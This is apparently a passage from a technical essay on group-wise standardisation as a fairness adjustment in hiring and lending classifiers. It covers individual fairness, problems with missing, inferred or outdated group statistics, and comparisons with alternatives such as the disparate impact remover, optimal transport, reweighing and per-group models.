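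Lazri and colleagues argue that a correction between groups should not reorder people within a group. In their example, two women have loan scores of 0.50 and 0.25, and two men, Carl and Dan, have 0.75 and 0.50. A loan officer could match the men's scores to the women's by cutting Carl's to 0.25, but Carl would then rank below Dan despite having the stronger application. Giving Carl 0.50 and Dan 0.25 would also match the women's scores, and it would keep Carl ahead of Dan.

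Their definition of within-group fairness requires a correction to preserve the order of people's original scores and, approximately, the distances between them. Their own method of converting features starts from an ordinary model's scores. It pairs people in each group with people of the same relative standing in the whole population, then uses these pairs to convert new applicants' features. They aim for the ordinary model to rank members of a group in nearly the same order before and after the conversion.

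Group-wise standardisation fails this standard in A, where Q overtakes P, but the standard is only valid if the original order was right. Q's lead in A is deserved if the writing test understates the differences in ability within A, but not if members of A differ less in writing ability.

### Should similar people receive similar treatment?

A common objection to group-wise standardisation is that two people with the same record can receive different decisions. It rests on the principle of individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) made precise in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They require that

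D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every two people x and y. M(x) is the set of probabilities with which x receives each possible decision, D measures how far two people's probabilities differ, and d measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. If two people are alike for that purpose, d is 0 and their chances must be equal.

Suppose an employer hires by lottery, and each applicant's chance of being hired equals their predicted chance of success. With a weight of 1.5 and a constant of 0, someone with a mark of 58 has a 43% chance of being hired in group A and an 82% chance in group B, so D is 0.39. If people with equal marks count as alike, d is 0 and the rule is unfair.

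Even on raw marks, a sharp cut-off breaks the principle. It treats people with identical marks identically, but it gives opposite decisions to people just above and just below it. Friedler and colleagues prove a general version of this result for yes/no decisions and other decisions with a fixed set of outcomes.

The usual reply, which Dwork and colleagues describe themselves, is that marks are the wrong measure of similarity. Unequal access to resources may have left some people's potential undeveloped, so it may be better to compare the strongest members of a disadvantaged group with the strongest members of the other group than with people who have the same marks. They suggest changing the distances between members of different groups while keeping those within each group the same, except perhaps for rescaling.

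With one feature, group-wise standardisation does exactly this. It treats a 58 in B as equivalent to a 70 in A and rescales the distances within each group. With several features, it can go further than Dwork and colleagues suggest, because it may rescale each feature by a different amount and so reorder people, as it did with P and Q.

In the hiring examples, the reply is correct only if the gap comes from measurement bias, because the two people with a 58 then have different chances of success. If the gap is real, both have a 65% chance. Friedler and colleagues point out that, in that case, members of the better-performing group receive worse decisions than less skilled members of the other group.

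Some versions of the reply do not depend on the test being faulty. Friedler and colleagues describe one college that wants to admit people by their potential at birth, and another that wants admissions to act as a social equaliser. Either might treat the groups as equal even if their present skills differ, because it does not want to hold applicants' circumstances against them. The disagreement is about when in life people should have equal opportunities, so evidence that marks predict later grades would not refute the college's position, though it would show how much the policy lowers grades.

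Treating everyone's record identically can also be a mistake. Dwork and colleagues imagine a group whose most talented students go into science and engineering and whose weaker students go into finance, while the rest of the population follows the reverse pattern. An organisation that looks for economics students in both groups would choose the wrong members of the first. This is a good reason to take group membership into account, but group-wise standardisation would not solve the problem. The SDs are always positive, so a feature that raises the score in one group also raises it in the other.

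Dwork and colleagues want the measure of similarity to be public and open to debate, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. In group-wise standardisation, the measure instead depends on the group means and SDs in whatever data the analyst has. An organisation that uses it would still need to argue that a 58 in B and a 70 in A are equivalent for the job.

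### Who benefits within a group?

Treating groups equally can still leave bias among members of the same group. Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Social Norm Bias* using 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations. They removed names, titles and gendered pronouns, then trained models to predict each person's occupation from the rest of the text. To measure how closely each biography followed feminine norms, they used a separate model to estimate how likely it was to have originally used "she".

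For each occupation, the researchers checked whether the occupation model gave higher probabilities to women in that occupation whose biographies read as more feminine or less feminine. They then correlated the results with the share of women in the occupation. A high correlation means that the more men dominate an occupation, the more the model tends to favour women whose biographies read as less feminine. A correlation of zero means there is no such pattern.

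The table gives the results for models that represent each biography by the average of its word embeddings. The gap in true positive rates is the typical difference between women and men across occupations. The last column repeats the test with a measure of femininity that ignores words relevant to the occupation.

| Method | Gap in true positive rates | Norm correlation | Norm correlation, irrelevant words only |
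|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs for women and men | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Separate classifiers for women and men | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Reweighting the training data | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Reductions (retraining with adjusted costs for errors) | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Training the model to hide gender | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

Separate cut-offs closed the gap between women and men completely but did not affect the norm correlation, because they changed how many women got through without changing how the model ranked them. Training the model to hide gender reduced the norm correlation most but left the largest gap between women and men.

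The evidence is weaker for more capable language models. With BERT, which takes account of a word's context, the three methods tested gave correlations of 0.46 to 0.48. Excluding occupation-relevant words from the measure of femininity reduced these correlations to roughly zero. That measure was also rough, since the model behind it predicted the pronoun correctly only 68% of the time.

None of these methods rescales features by group, so the study did not test group-wise standardisation. Separate cut-offs come closest. In a linear model with fixed weights, subtracting the group means changes every woman's score by the same amount, which is equivalent to giving women a different cut-off. The norm correlation would therefore stay the same. Dividing by the SDs can reorder women, and retraining can change the weights, so the full adjustment might reduce or increase the correlation. Separate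 classifiers also give each group its own slopes, as group-wise standardisation does, but they learn those slopes from outcomes.

Suppose one feature counts assertive words, which men use more often on average, and the model gives it a positive weight. Group-wise standardisation removes men's average advantage on this feature, but the women with the highest z-scores are still those who write most like men. That may be reasonable if the words are relevant to the job, as Cheng and colleagues accept for "computer" in a software engineer's biography. If the words are irrelevant, women who use fewer of them lose out to other women, even when men and women are selected at equal rates.

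## What problems appear when the classifier is put to use?

A classifier that uses group-wise standardisation can do well in testing and still make wrong decisions in use if a new applicant's group label is missing or wrong, or if the group averages don't fit the people now applying.

Suppose a new applicant scores 58 in the running example. The system finds the applicant's group and uses that group's mean and SD to convert the mark to a z-score. The test is the only feature, so the z-score is also the classifier's score, which the system compares with the cut-off of 0.5. A member of B gets +1.0 and passes. If the system wrongly lists the same person under A, the score is −0.2 and the person fails. Both scores are ordinary, so someone checking them would not notice the mistake.

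### Missing labels

Many applicants' records have no group label. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 3.4 million people who applied for jobs through pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games. Race was missing for 60% of them and gender for 52%, partly because each employer decides whether pymetrics may collect such data.

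The system therefore needs a rule for people without a group label. The simplest is to use the pooled mean and SD, which gives a mark of 58 a standardised score of +0.29 and sets the required mark at 60.2, between the 65 required in A and the 54 required in B. A member of A with a mark of 62 would gain by refusing to state their group, and would gain even more by claiming to belong to B. The applicant from B with a 58 would be rejected if they refused. If nobody gave a label, the system would select 49% of A and 10% of B, almost the same percentages as under the raw cut-off of 60.

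### Inferred labels

Some organisations infer race from names and addresses. A common American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each racial group, it multiplies the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to the group by the share of the group who live in the applicant's area, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that this is false when relatives live near each other.

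A wrong group label means that a person's features are standardised with the wrong group's statistics, and it also distorts those statistics when they are calculated. Xin and colleagues prove that when an audit of insurance prices uses inferred race, each group's estimate becomes a weighted mixture of the true groups' values. Group means stored for standardisation would mix in the same way.

Suppose a tool labels every member of A correctly but also labels 30% of B as A, regardless of their marks. With 1,000 people in each group, 85% of the labels are right. The people labelled A now have a mean of 57.7 and an SD of 10.5, so their cut-off falls from 65 to 62.9. The cut-off for people labelled B stays at 54.

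| Group | Selected |
|---|---|
| Labelled A | 30.9% |
| Labelled B | 30.9% |
| Really in A | 38.5% |
| Really in B | 23.2% |

An audit with the same inferred labels would report perfect parity, although the true adverse impact ratio is 0.60.

*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) explains when an audit that uses error-prone group labels is reliable. If the label errors are random and unrelated to a person's other features, exact parity between the labelled groups guarantees exact parity between the true groups, provided the classifier does not use the label when it makes decisions. Group-wise standardisation uses the label in every decision, so it loses this guarantee. A system can use noisy labels safely if it corrects for a known error rate, as the paper's own method does, but the errors of a tool like BISG also vary with neighbourhood and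 income.

Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested inferred labels in a different adjustment, a LinkedIn algorithm that reorders a list of candidates so that each group's share near the top matches its share of the population. They used the error rates of five real inference tools, which tended to misclassify members of minorities as White. The resulting rankings were often much closer to the original unfair ranking than to the one produced with correct labels. In some cases, the reordering disadvantaged a group that the original ranking had not. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels in such algorithms unless the inferences are extremely accurate.

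An organisation with inaccurate group labels may do better with a method that does not need them. Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared fair classifiers on four real datasets. Methods that ignored group labels or allowed for errors in them could perform about as well as methods that relied on them.

Another option is to use the estimated probability that a person belongs to each group, instead of a single group label. The method in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) uses these probabilities to adjust each decision. Its fairness guarantee requires them to be multicalibrated, so a poor inference tool would still cause unfair decisions.

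### People in several groups, or in none

Even a complete and honest answer may not match a stored group. pymetrics offered applicants around the world the United States government's racial categories, though many lived in India or Britain. Applicants could choose "Other", but a z-score within "Other" compares them with people they may have little in common with. Booth and colleagues left non-binary participants out of their interview experiment, so it doesn't show how to standardise non-binary people's features.

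Suppose the applicant with a 58 has one parent from A and one from B. The analyst could use the pooled statistics (+0.29), average the two groups' means and SDs (+0.33), or average the two z-scores (+0.40). The applicant fails under all three rules, but would pass if the form allowed only one answer and they chose B. The analyst could also create a separate mixed group if it had enough members. The analyst can't tell from the marks which choice is right, so the organisation has to set a rule in advance and be able to defend it.

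Standardising for one trait can also miss gaps between groups defined by two traits. Suppose young women and older men average 60 on a test, young men and older women average 50, and the four groups are equal in size. Women and men then both average 55, as do younger and older people. Standardising by sex alone or by age alone would not remove the ten-mark gaps.

Standardising within each combination of sex and age would give every combination the same feature averages, which would also keep the averages equal between women and men and between age groups. But the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so reference data on 1,000 people would average only 25 people per combination.

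### Small groups

When a group's mean is estimated from 25 people, its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is 1/√25 = 0.2 SD, or 1.6 marks in group B. If the estimate is 0.2 SD too high, a cut-off of 0.5 selects 24.2% of the group instead of 30.9%. If it is 0.2 SD too low, the cut-off selects 38.2%.

An error in a group's estimated mean shifts everyone in the group in the same direction, so it doesn't average out over many decisions. It shows up only in new applicants, because every group's standardised average in the reference data is 0 regardless of the error. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 SD takes 400 people per group, and an error of that size still moves the selection rate to 29.1% or 32.6%, depending on its direction.

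The estimated SD is also uncertain, by about 14% with 25 normally distributed marks. This has little effect at a cut-off of 0.5 but a large effect at the higher cut-off a selective employer would use. At a cut-off of 2, which should select 2.3% of the group, an SD that is 14% too large reduces the rate to 1.1%, and one that is 14% too small raises it to 4.4%.

A common remedy is shrinkage, which moves a small group's estimated mean towards the pooled mean:

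shrunk mean = w × group mean + (1 − w) × pooled mean

The weight w is n/(n + k), where n is the number of people from the group in the data. The average squared error is smallest when k is the variance within the group divided by the variance of the group means. In the running example, k for group B is 64/25 = 2.56.

Suppose the data include only five members of B, but the analyst knows that the groups are equal in size and uses 55 as the pooled mean. Then w is 0.66. The standard error of B's mean falls from 3.6 marks to 2.4, but the estimate averages 51.7 instead of 50. A cut-off based on 51.7 selects 23.8% of B instead of 30.9%.

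Shrinkage therefore reduces the parity that the adjustment was meant to achieve, most of all for the smallest groups. With 25 members of B in the data, w is 0.91 and B's reference mean moves by less than half a mark. The shift also depends on how the analyst calculates the pooled mean. Averaging everyone in data dominated by A would put the pooled mean close to 60, and shrinkage would then pull B's reference mean further towards A's.

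### Which people supply the averages?

Even precise reference statistics can be unsuitable if they come from a population that differs from the people being classified. For example, a company might calculate them from all its past applicants, but the applicants for one job may not be typical of them.

Suppose the company has two jobs that attract equal numbers of applicants. Members of A average 60 at both. Members of B average 54 at one and 46 at the other, which gives the same overall mean of 50 and SD of 8 as before. The company uses the overall statistics, so applicants for either job need a mark of 65 if they are in A and 54 if they are in B.

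| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job where B averages 54 | 30.9% | 50.0% | 0.62 |
| Job where B averages 46 | 30.9% | 12.4% | 0.40 |
| Both jobs together | 30.9% | 31.2% | 0.99 |

The overall figures look almost perfect, but within each job the ratio of the groups' selection rates is far below 0.8, the level that US guidelines treat as a warning sign. Standardising with separate statistics for each job would fix this, but those statistics would be noisier because each set would come from fewer people.

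The pymetrics study shows that gaps of this kind occur in real hiring data. Bommasani and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest was therefore 0.90, and an earlier analysis by pymetrics had also found no cause for concern in the combined figures.

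The researchers then tested each position separately, counting a gap only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.62% of the positions they could test, and against Asian applicants at 5.32%. The first group of positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications, and the second received about 15% of Asian applicants'. The true extent may be greater, because most applicants didn't give their race and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants did.

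The study tests how to audit a hiring system, not group-wise standardisation, and it does not establish why the gaps arose. pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before using it. It trained the models to distinguish an employer's current staff from random people in its database, so the gaps may have arisen because later applicants differed from both.

Combining the stages of a hiring process can hide gaps too. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, not a significant difference. Checking each stage separately revealed five disparities, including a ratio of 0.786 in shortlisting for jobs with mid-range salaries. An organisation that standardises by group should therefore check selection rates for each job and each stage, not just overall.

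### When the averages go out of date

Reference statistics also become outdated. Suppose everyone's marks rise by five over a few years, so that A now averages 65 and B averages 55. If the system keeps the old statistics, the required marks stay at 65 and 54, and it selects 50% of A and 55% of B. The rates differ because five marks are 0.5 SD in A but 0.625 SD in B.

Recalculating the means restores equal selection rates of 30.9% and raises the required marks to 70 and 59. The applicant from B with a 58 would have passed under the old statistics and now fails. That result is right if the test has become easier, but not if people have learned more and the employer still needs the same level of skill. Updated z-scores can't show a general improvement, because each group's average is always 0.

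Updating the group statistics can also change what a score predicts. In the hiring example with a real gap, a z-score of 1 in group B meant a mark of 58 and a 65% chance of success before the update, and a mark of 63 and an 83% chance after it. The organisation has to check calibration again after each update, and probably retrain the classifier.

Frequent updates bring back the problem of small samples, because last month's applicants may be the most relevant but are fewer than those from the past three years.

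### Reusing scores and cut-offs

A z-score can't be interpreted without the mean and standard deviation used to compute it. Suppose a personnel file lists a standardised test score of 1.0. That is a raw score of 70 for a member of A and 58 for a member of B, but a later user who assumed pooled standardisation would read it as 65.3 for both.

Merging files that were standardised differently causes similar errors. If one office stores group-wise scores and another stores pooled ones, two members of B with the same mark of 58 appear as +1.0 and +0.29. A classifier trained on the merged file would treat that gap as a difference in ability.

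Storing scores over time carries the same risk. pymetrics keeps each applicant's game results and reuses them for other applications within 330 days. A company that did this with z-scores would have to recalculate them whenever the reference statistics were updated, or it would compare people by different standards. The safest practice is to store every score with the raw mark, the group label used and the date of the reference statistics.

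Cut-offs don't transfer reliably between employers either. Suppose another employer adopts the cut-off of 0.5, but its applicants from A average 70. If it also adopts the old mean and SD, it requires a score of 65 from them and selects 69%. If it calculates its own mean and SD, and the SD is still 10, it requires 75 and selects 31%. Sharing a model between employers is realistic, since 42 of the pymetrics models served positions at more than one company.

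### When one group's marks are less reliable

Even with correct labels and up-to-date averages, a problem remains if the test measures one group less precisely than another. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, give the example of recruiters with little experience of judging women for top executive jobs. Their model assumes that true quality has the same distribution in both groups and that only the amount of random noise in the marks differs.

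An earlier example fits this model. True skill has an SD of 8 in both groups, but noise with an SD of 6 raises the SD of A's marks to 10. Suppose the groups have equal sizes and equal means, and an employer selects the top 10% overall. The table compares three rules, with skill measured in marks above the mean.

| Rule | Selected from A | Selected from B | Average true skill of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
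| Same raw cut-off for everyone | 12.5% | 7.5% | 12.3 |
| Group-wise z-scores | 10% | 10% | 12.6 |
| Best estimate of each person's skill | 7.5% | 12.5% | 12.8 |

A common raw cut-off selects a larger share of the noisier group, because more of its members get very high marks by luck. Emelianov and colleagues prove that equal selection rates always give better results than this cut-off in their model, unless the employer selects exactly half the applicants, in which case the two rules are the same. So in this model, group-wise standardisation improves both parity and the quality of those selected. The best rule selects an even smaller share of the noisier group, because it discounts high marks that are probably partly due to luck.

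They also tested the idea on the marks of 384,977 people who took an Indian university entrance exam in 2009. They treated the real marks as true quality and added artificial noise, in most tests more for women than for men. When the women's marks were much noisier, selecting women and men at equal rates raised the average quality of those selected by up to about 30%. When the noise was similar, equal rates lowered it by about 2% if few people were selected, because more men had very high marks. The benefit therefore depends on large differences in noise and small differences in true quality.

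Even when selection rates are equal, the people selected from one group can be more skilled on average than those selected from the other. In the example, those selected by group-wise z-scores have an average true skill of 11.2 marks above the mean in A and 14.0 in B. More generally, *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) proves that if two groups differ only in the size of the noise and have equal selection rates, the share of selected people who meet any given standard of quality is never higher in the noisier group. An employer might conclude from later performance that members of A are less able, although both groups were equally skilled before selection.

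The ordering can reverse if the employer instead applies one fixed cut-off to everyone. Lu and Smits show that when true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, and more than about 80% of people would pass without noise, a little noise raises the average quality of those who pass, because it fails many people whose true quality is just above the cut-off. Decisions still become worse overall. Later performance alone is therefore a poor guide to which group the test measures well.

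Rescaling the marks can't recover information that the test never captured. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) models a college that can cancel any average bias against a group. The college still can't tell which members of a poorly measured group are the strongest, and affirmative action does not fully solve this. A more reliable test or a second measurement would help more than a different rescaling formula.

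The effect of noise changes again when people apply to several places. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2025) considers colleges that divide each applicant's score by the standard deviation of their group. Every college then ranks the groups equally, but a precisely measured applicant gets similar scores everywhere, while a noisily measured applicant who scores low at one college may still score high at another.

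Suppose two employers each pass the top half of each group, and everyone applies to both. B's marks contain no noise, so the same 50% of B fail at both employers. In A, where the two employers' scores correlate at 0.64, only 36% fail at both. Castera and colleagues prove that, with two colleges and too few places for everyone, the group whose scores agree more closely is more likely to be left without a place, even though each college's ranking has perfect parity.

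## How does it compare with other adjustments?

Group-wise standardisation needs little computation or storage because it uses only a mean and a standard deviation for each feature in each group. Some alternatives match more of each group's distribution than these two values. Others leave the features unchanged and adjust the training data, the model or the cut-off. Many of these alternatives also need a new applicant's group label, but some use group labels only during training.

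### Matching by rank

A z-score compares people by their distance from their group's mean. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) introduced the disparate impact remover, which compares them by rank. The remover finds the share of a person's own group that scored lower, looks up the mark at that rank in each group, and gives the person the median of those marks, which is the midpoint when there are two groups.

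In the running example, a mark of 58 in group B is higher than 84.1% of B's marks. The mark at that rank is 70 in A and 58 in B, so the person receives the average of the two, 64. A mark of 58 in A is higher than 42.1% of A's marks and becomes 53.2 in the same way. After the adjustment, both groups have a mean of 55 and an SD of 9.

When marks follow a bell curve, this repair is the z-score in other units, because every repaired mark equals 55 + 9z. The two methods differ when the groups' distributions have different shapes. Suppose B's marks still have a mean of 50 and an SD of 8, but follow an exponential distribution that starts at 42 and has a long upper tail. The table shows which mark in A each method treats as equal to a given mark in B.

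| Mark in B | z-score in B | Equal mark in A by z-score | Share of B with lower marks | Equal mark in A by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | −0.5 | 55 | 39.3% | 57.3 |
| 50 | 0 | 60 | 63.2% | 63.4 |
| 58 | 1 | 70 | 86.5% | 71.0 |
| 66 | 2 | 80 | 95.0% | 76.5 |

A 66 in B and an 80 in A have the same z-score, although 5% of B score above 66 and only 2.3% of A score above 80. Matching by rank gives equal selection rates at every cut-off on a single continuous feature, whatever its shape. But it requires the whole distribution of each group's marks, which can't be estimated reliably from a small group. In a group of 25, ranks move in steps of four percentage points.

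Ranks don't solve the problem of yes/no features. If 30% of A and 50% of B have a feature, the people without it fill the bottom 70% of ranks in A and the bottom 50% in B. Giving them all the middle rank (35% in A, 25% in B) would again reveal their group, so the analyst would have to break ties at random. The remover also repairs one feature at a time, so differences between the groups in how features correlate remain.

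Feldman and colleagues show how predictable the group must be for a classifier to have an adverse impact ratio below 0.8. If such a classifier selects a share β of the lower group, it selects more than 1.25β of the higher group. If we then guess that everyone it selects belongs to the higher group and everyone else to the lower, we are wrong for a share β of the lower group and less than 1 − 1.25β of the higher group, so the average of the two error rates is below 1/2 − β/8.

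If no model can guess the group with an average error as low as a certain limit, the ratio of the groups' selection rates cannot fall below 0.8. The limit is 46.25% for a classifier that selects 30% of the group with the lower selection rate. For one that selects 2% of that group, the limit is 49.75%, which is too close to the 50% error of random guessing to be a useful check.

### Partial repair

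The remover has a dial, the repair level, that moves each mark only part of the way to its repaired value. At a level of 0.5, a 58 in B becomes 61, halfway to 64. With the original bell-curve marks and a cut-off of 60, the dial has these effects:

| Repair level | Selected from A | Selected from B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.6% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 39.6% | 18.9% | 0.48 |
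| 0.85 | 32.1% | 25.8% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 28.9% | 28.9% | 1.00 |

Halving the gap between the average marks still leaves the ratio far below 0.8. An analyst could also mix raw marks with rescaled z-scores in the same way, so being able to adjust the mix is not in itself a reason to prefer ranks.

In *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, Poe and El Mestari (2023) tested the remover on three invented datasets. The variation between groups, relative to the variation within them, fell by 42–46% at a repair level of 0.3, by 66–70% at 0.5 and by more than 99% at 1. They object that full repair changes the data most, which makes predictions less accurate if the original data were representative.

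That objection is right when the gap in the feature comes with a matching gap in outcomes. In their third dataset, however, the groups had different average values but the same share of favourable outcomes, so removing the gap need not have reduced accuracy.

### Matching several features together

Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics that finds how to turn one distribution into another with the least change to the values, usually measured by the average squared distance they move. With one feature, the solution keeps everyone's rank, so it gives the same conversion as the remover. In the running example, it changes marks by about 5.1 (the square root of the average squared change), which is the smallest change that gives the two groups the same distribution.

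With several jointly normal features, optimal transport reduces to matching the groups' means and covariances. (The covariance of two features is their correlation times both SDs.) In the earlier example, two standardised features have a correlation of 0.2 in one group and 0.8 in the other. Optimal transport stretches or shrinks two quantities, the sum of a person's z-scores and the difference between them:

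| | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum multiplied by | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| Difference multiplied by | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| z-scores of 2 and 0 become | 1.86 and 0.36 | 2.41 and −0.59 |

A cut-off of 2 on the sum now selects 12.3% of each group, compared with 9.8% and 14.6% before. The two groups' selection rates are equal for any weights and any kind of model, including decision trees.

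But the adjusted value of one feature now depends on the other. Someone in the second group who is average on an interview gets −0.59 for it because their test score is high, which would be hard to justify in a rejection letter. The method also needs much more data, because with 100 features it has to estimate 4,950 correlations in each group as well as 100 means and 100 SDs.

Lazri and colleagues avoid estimating all those correlations by working backwards from the scores of an ordinary model. They pair each person in the training data with someone whose score has the same relative standing in the whole population. To convert a new applicant's features, the system finds the ten most similar people in the applicant's own group and averages the features of the people paired with them, giving closer matches more weight.

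They tested the method on the Adult income data, COMPAS, and law student records, where the model had to predict bar exam results. They compared it with a training penalty on differences between the groups' score distributions. The table gives their results for logistic regression. AUROC measures how well the model ranks people on its prediction task, and the gap is the difference in selection rates, averaged over all cut-offs.

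| Data | AUROC: ordinary | AUROC: converted | AUROC: penalty | Gap: ordinary | Gap: converted | Gap: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.901 | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.186 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COMPAS | 0.740 | 0.718 | 0.588 | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Law students | 0.869 | 0.818 | 0.712 | 0.197 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The conversion and the penalised model both nearly closed the gap, but the conversion kept more of the model's ability to rank people. The comparison was uneven because only the conversion used each new person's group. Lazri and colleagues did not test plain group-wise standardisation, so the results don't show whether the extra work was necessary. Their system must also store the whole training dataset, and it assumes that people with similar scores have similar features. If they don't, the averages may combine features in ways that no real person could have.

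### Using the group only in training

Pandey, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *GroupMixNorm Layer for Learning Fair Models*, standardise by group inside a neural network. Such a network passes data through a series of layers, each of which produces a new set of numbers. Between layers, GroupMixNorm replaces each number z with

γ(z − μ_g)/σ_g + β

where γ is a weighted average of the two groups' SDs and β is the same weighted average of their means. The software draws a new random weight for each batch of training cases. With the settings in the paper, about 81% of the draws put more than nine-tenths of the weight on one group, so most batches give everyone roughly one group's mean and SD.

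After training, the layer passes numbers through unchanged and needs no group label. On the Adult data, the network had an average precision of 0.77 (1 would mean it ranked every high earner above everyone else). The gaps in selection rates and error rates between women and men were below 0.03. The gaps also stayed smaller than those of competing methods when the researchers trained on White and Black people and tested on other racial groups as well.

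GroupMixNorm could not have closed the gap in the running example. The trained network's only input would be the raw mark, and if higher marks raised the score, any cut-off would still select a larger share of group A. The method therefore needs other features that predict the outcome but reveal less about the group.

Another option is to adjust the outcomes that the model learns to predict, called labels. This makes sense when the labels are human ratings and the raters may be biased. Mohamed and Schuller (2022), in *Normalise for Fairness*, replace each label y with

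ŷ = σ(y − μ_g)/σ_g + μ

μ_g and σ_g are the mean and standard deviation of the labels in group g, and μ and σ are those of all the labels. The researchers used 10,000 fifteen-second video clips that online workers had rated for five personality traits and for whether the speaker deserved a job interview. The table shows how strongly the predictions correlated with the speaker's gender or race, before and after the researchers normalised the labels by that attribute.

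| Prediction | Correlated with being | Original labels | Normalised labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Female | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Extroversion | Female | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Openness | Female | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Interview | African-American | −0.13 | −0.06 |

Normalising by gender barely changed accuracy, defined as 100% minus the average error. Normalising by race lowered accuracy for White speakers from 91.70% to 91.37%. This loss is larger than it looks because predicting the same value for everyone already gives about 88.15%. Normalising by gender also left the correlation between interview predictions and race at −0.13, so gender and race need either separate corrections or a joint one.

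Mohamed and Schuller prove that training on the new labels has the same effect as minimising

(average squared error on the original labels) + 2 × Cov(p, y − ŷ)

where p is the prediction. The covariance is positive when predictions tend to be higher for people whose original labels were too generous, so training discourages the model from copying that pattern.

Normalising labels within each group cannot remove a gap that comes from the features. If raw test marks are the only input and each normalised label is a person's standing within their own group, a linear model would still predict labels 0.84 SDs higher for group A than for group B on average. The gap would be 0.97 SDs if the labels followed the raw marks. The video models had tens of thousands of features, which probably let them predict gender and cancel its effect.

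### Bins and weights

Organisations often sort values such as income into a few bins before they share data. In *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation*, Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues (2026) choose the boundaries so that every bin contains the same mix of groups as the whole dataset. The same boundaries apply to everyone, so binning a new person's value doesn't require knowing their group.

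A bin boundary can work only where the people below it have the same group mix as the population. In the running example, this happens at a mark of 10, far below almost everyone's mark, so no useful set of bins exists. In simulations by Asudeh and colleagues with group means one SD apart, only 1 of 30 datasets had a perfectly unbiased set of three bins. Allowing each bin's mix to differ from the population's by up to three percentage points solved this problem in their tests on real German loan data, where the groups differed much less.

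They also used the loan data to predict which applicants were high risk. Halving the bias in the bins raised a logistic regression's adverse impact ratio from 0.94 to 0.99 and its accuracy from 67% to 70%. But 70% of the people in this dataset are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would be just as accurate. The published ratios and gaps imply that the share of men approved rose from about 88% to about 94%, and the model became worse at finding risky loans. Part of the improvement in fairness may therefore come from approving nearly everyone.

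Reweighing leaves features and labels alone but makes some training cases count for more. Each case receives the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

In the hiring example with a real gap, 65% of A and 33% of B succeed. In training, a successful member of B is weighted as about 1.5 cases and a successful member of A as about 0.75, which makes success equally common in both groups in the weighted data.

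Oldfield and colleagues included reweighing and the disparate impact remover in their 2025 benchmark of methods that change the data. The benchmark reports the adverse impact ratio in three datasets before and after each adjustment:

| Data | Original | Reweighing | Disparate impact remover | Optimised pre-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| COMPAS | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
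| German loans | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

These figures can't support the paper's conclusion that the remover's changes are too weak to correct entrenched disparities. The figures compare how often each group has the favourable label in the data. The remover changes only features, so it has no effect on this measure, and group-wise standardisation would have none either. Reweighing scores exactly 1 because its formula guarantees it, and optimised pre-processing can change the labels.

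A fourth method, which learns a new representation of the data, gave all 1,000 German applicants the favourable label, so the ratio was perfect but the data was useless.

A fairer test would train a model on each version and compare the models' decisions. The paper reports this test only for reweighing, with logistic regression on the Adult data. Most measures of the gap between groups moved closer to zero, while balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) stayed about the same.

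### A separate model for each group

Training one model per group lets a feature have more weight in one group than in another, or even the opposite effect. *Comparing Approaches for Mitigating Intergroup Variability in Personality Recognition* (An and Levitan, 2018) compares this with group-wise standardisation. The data were recordings of 346 people speaking English, some native speakers of American English and the others of Mandarin. The models classified each speaker as high, medium or low on each of five personality traits, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

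| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no adjustment | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| One model, standardised by gender | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Women only | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Men only | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
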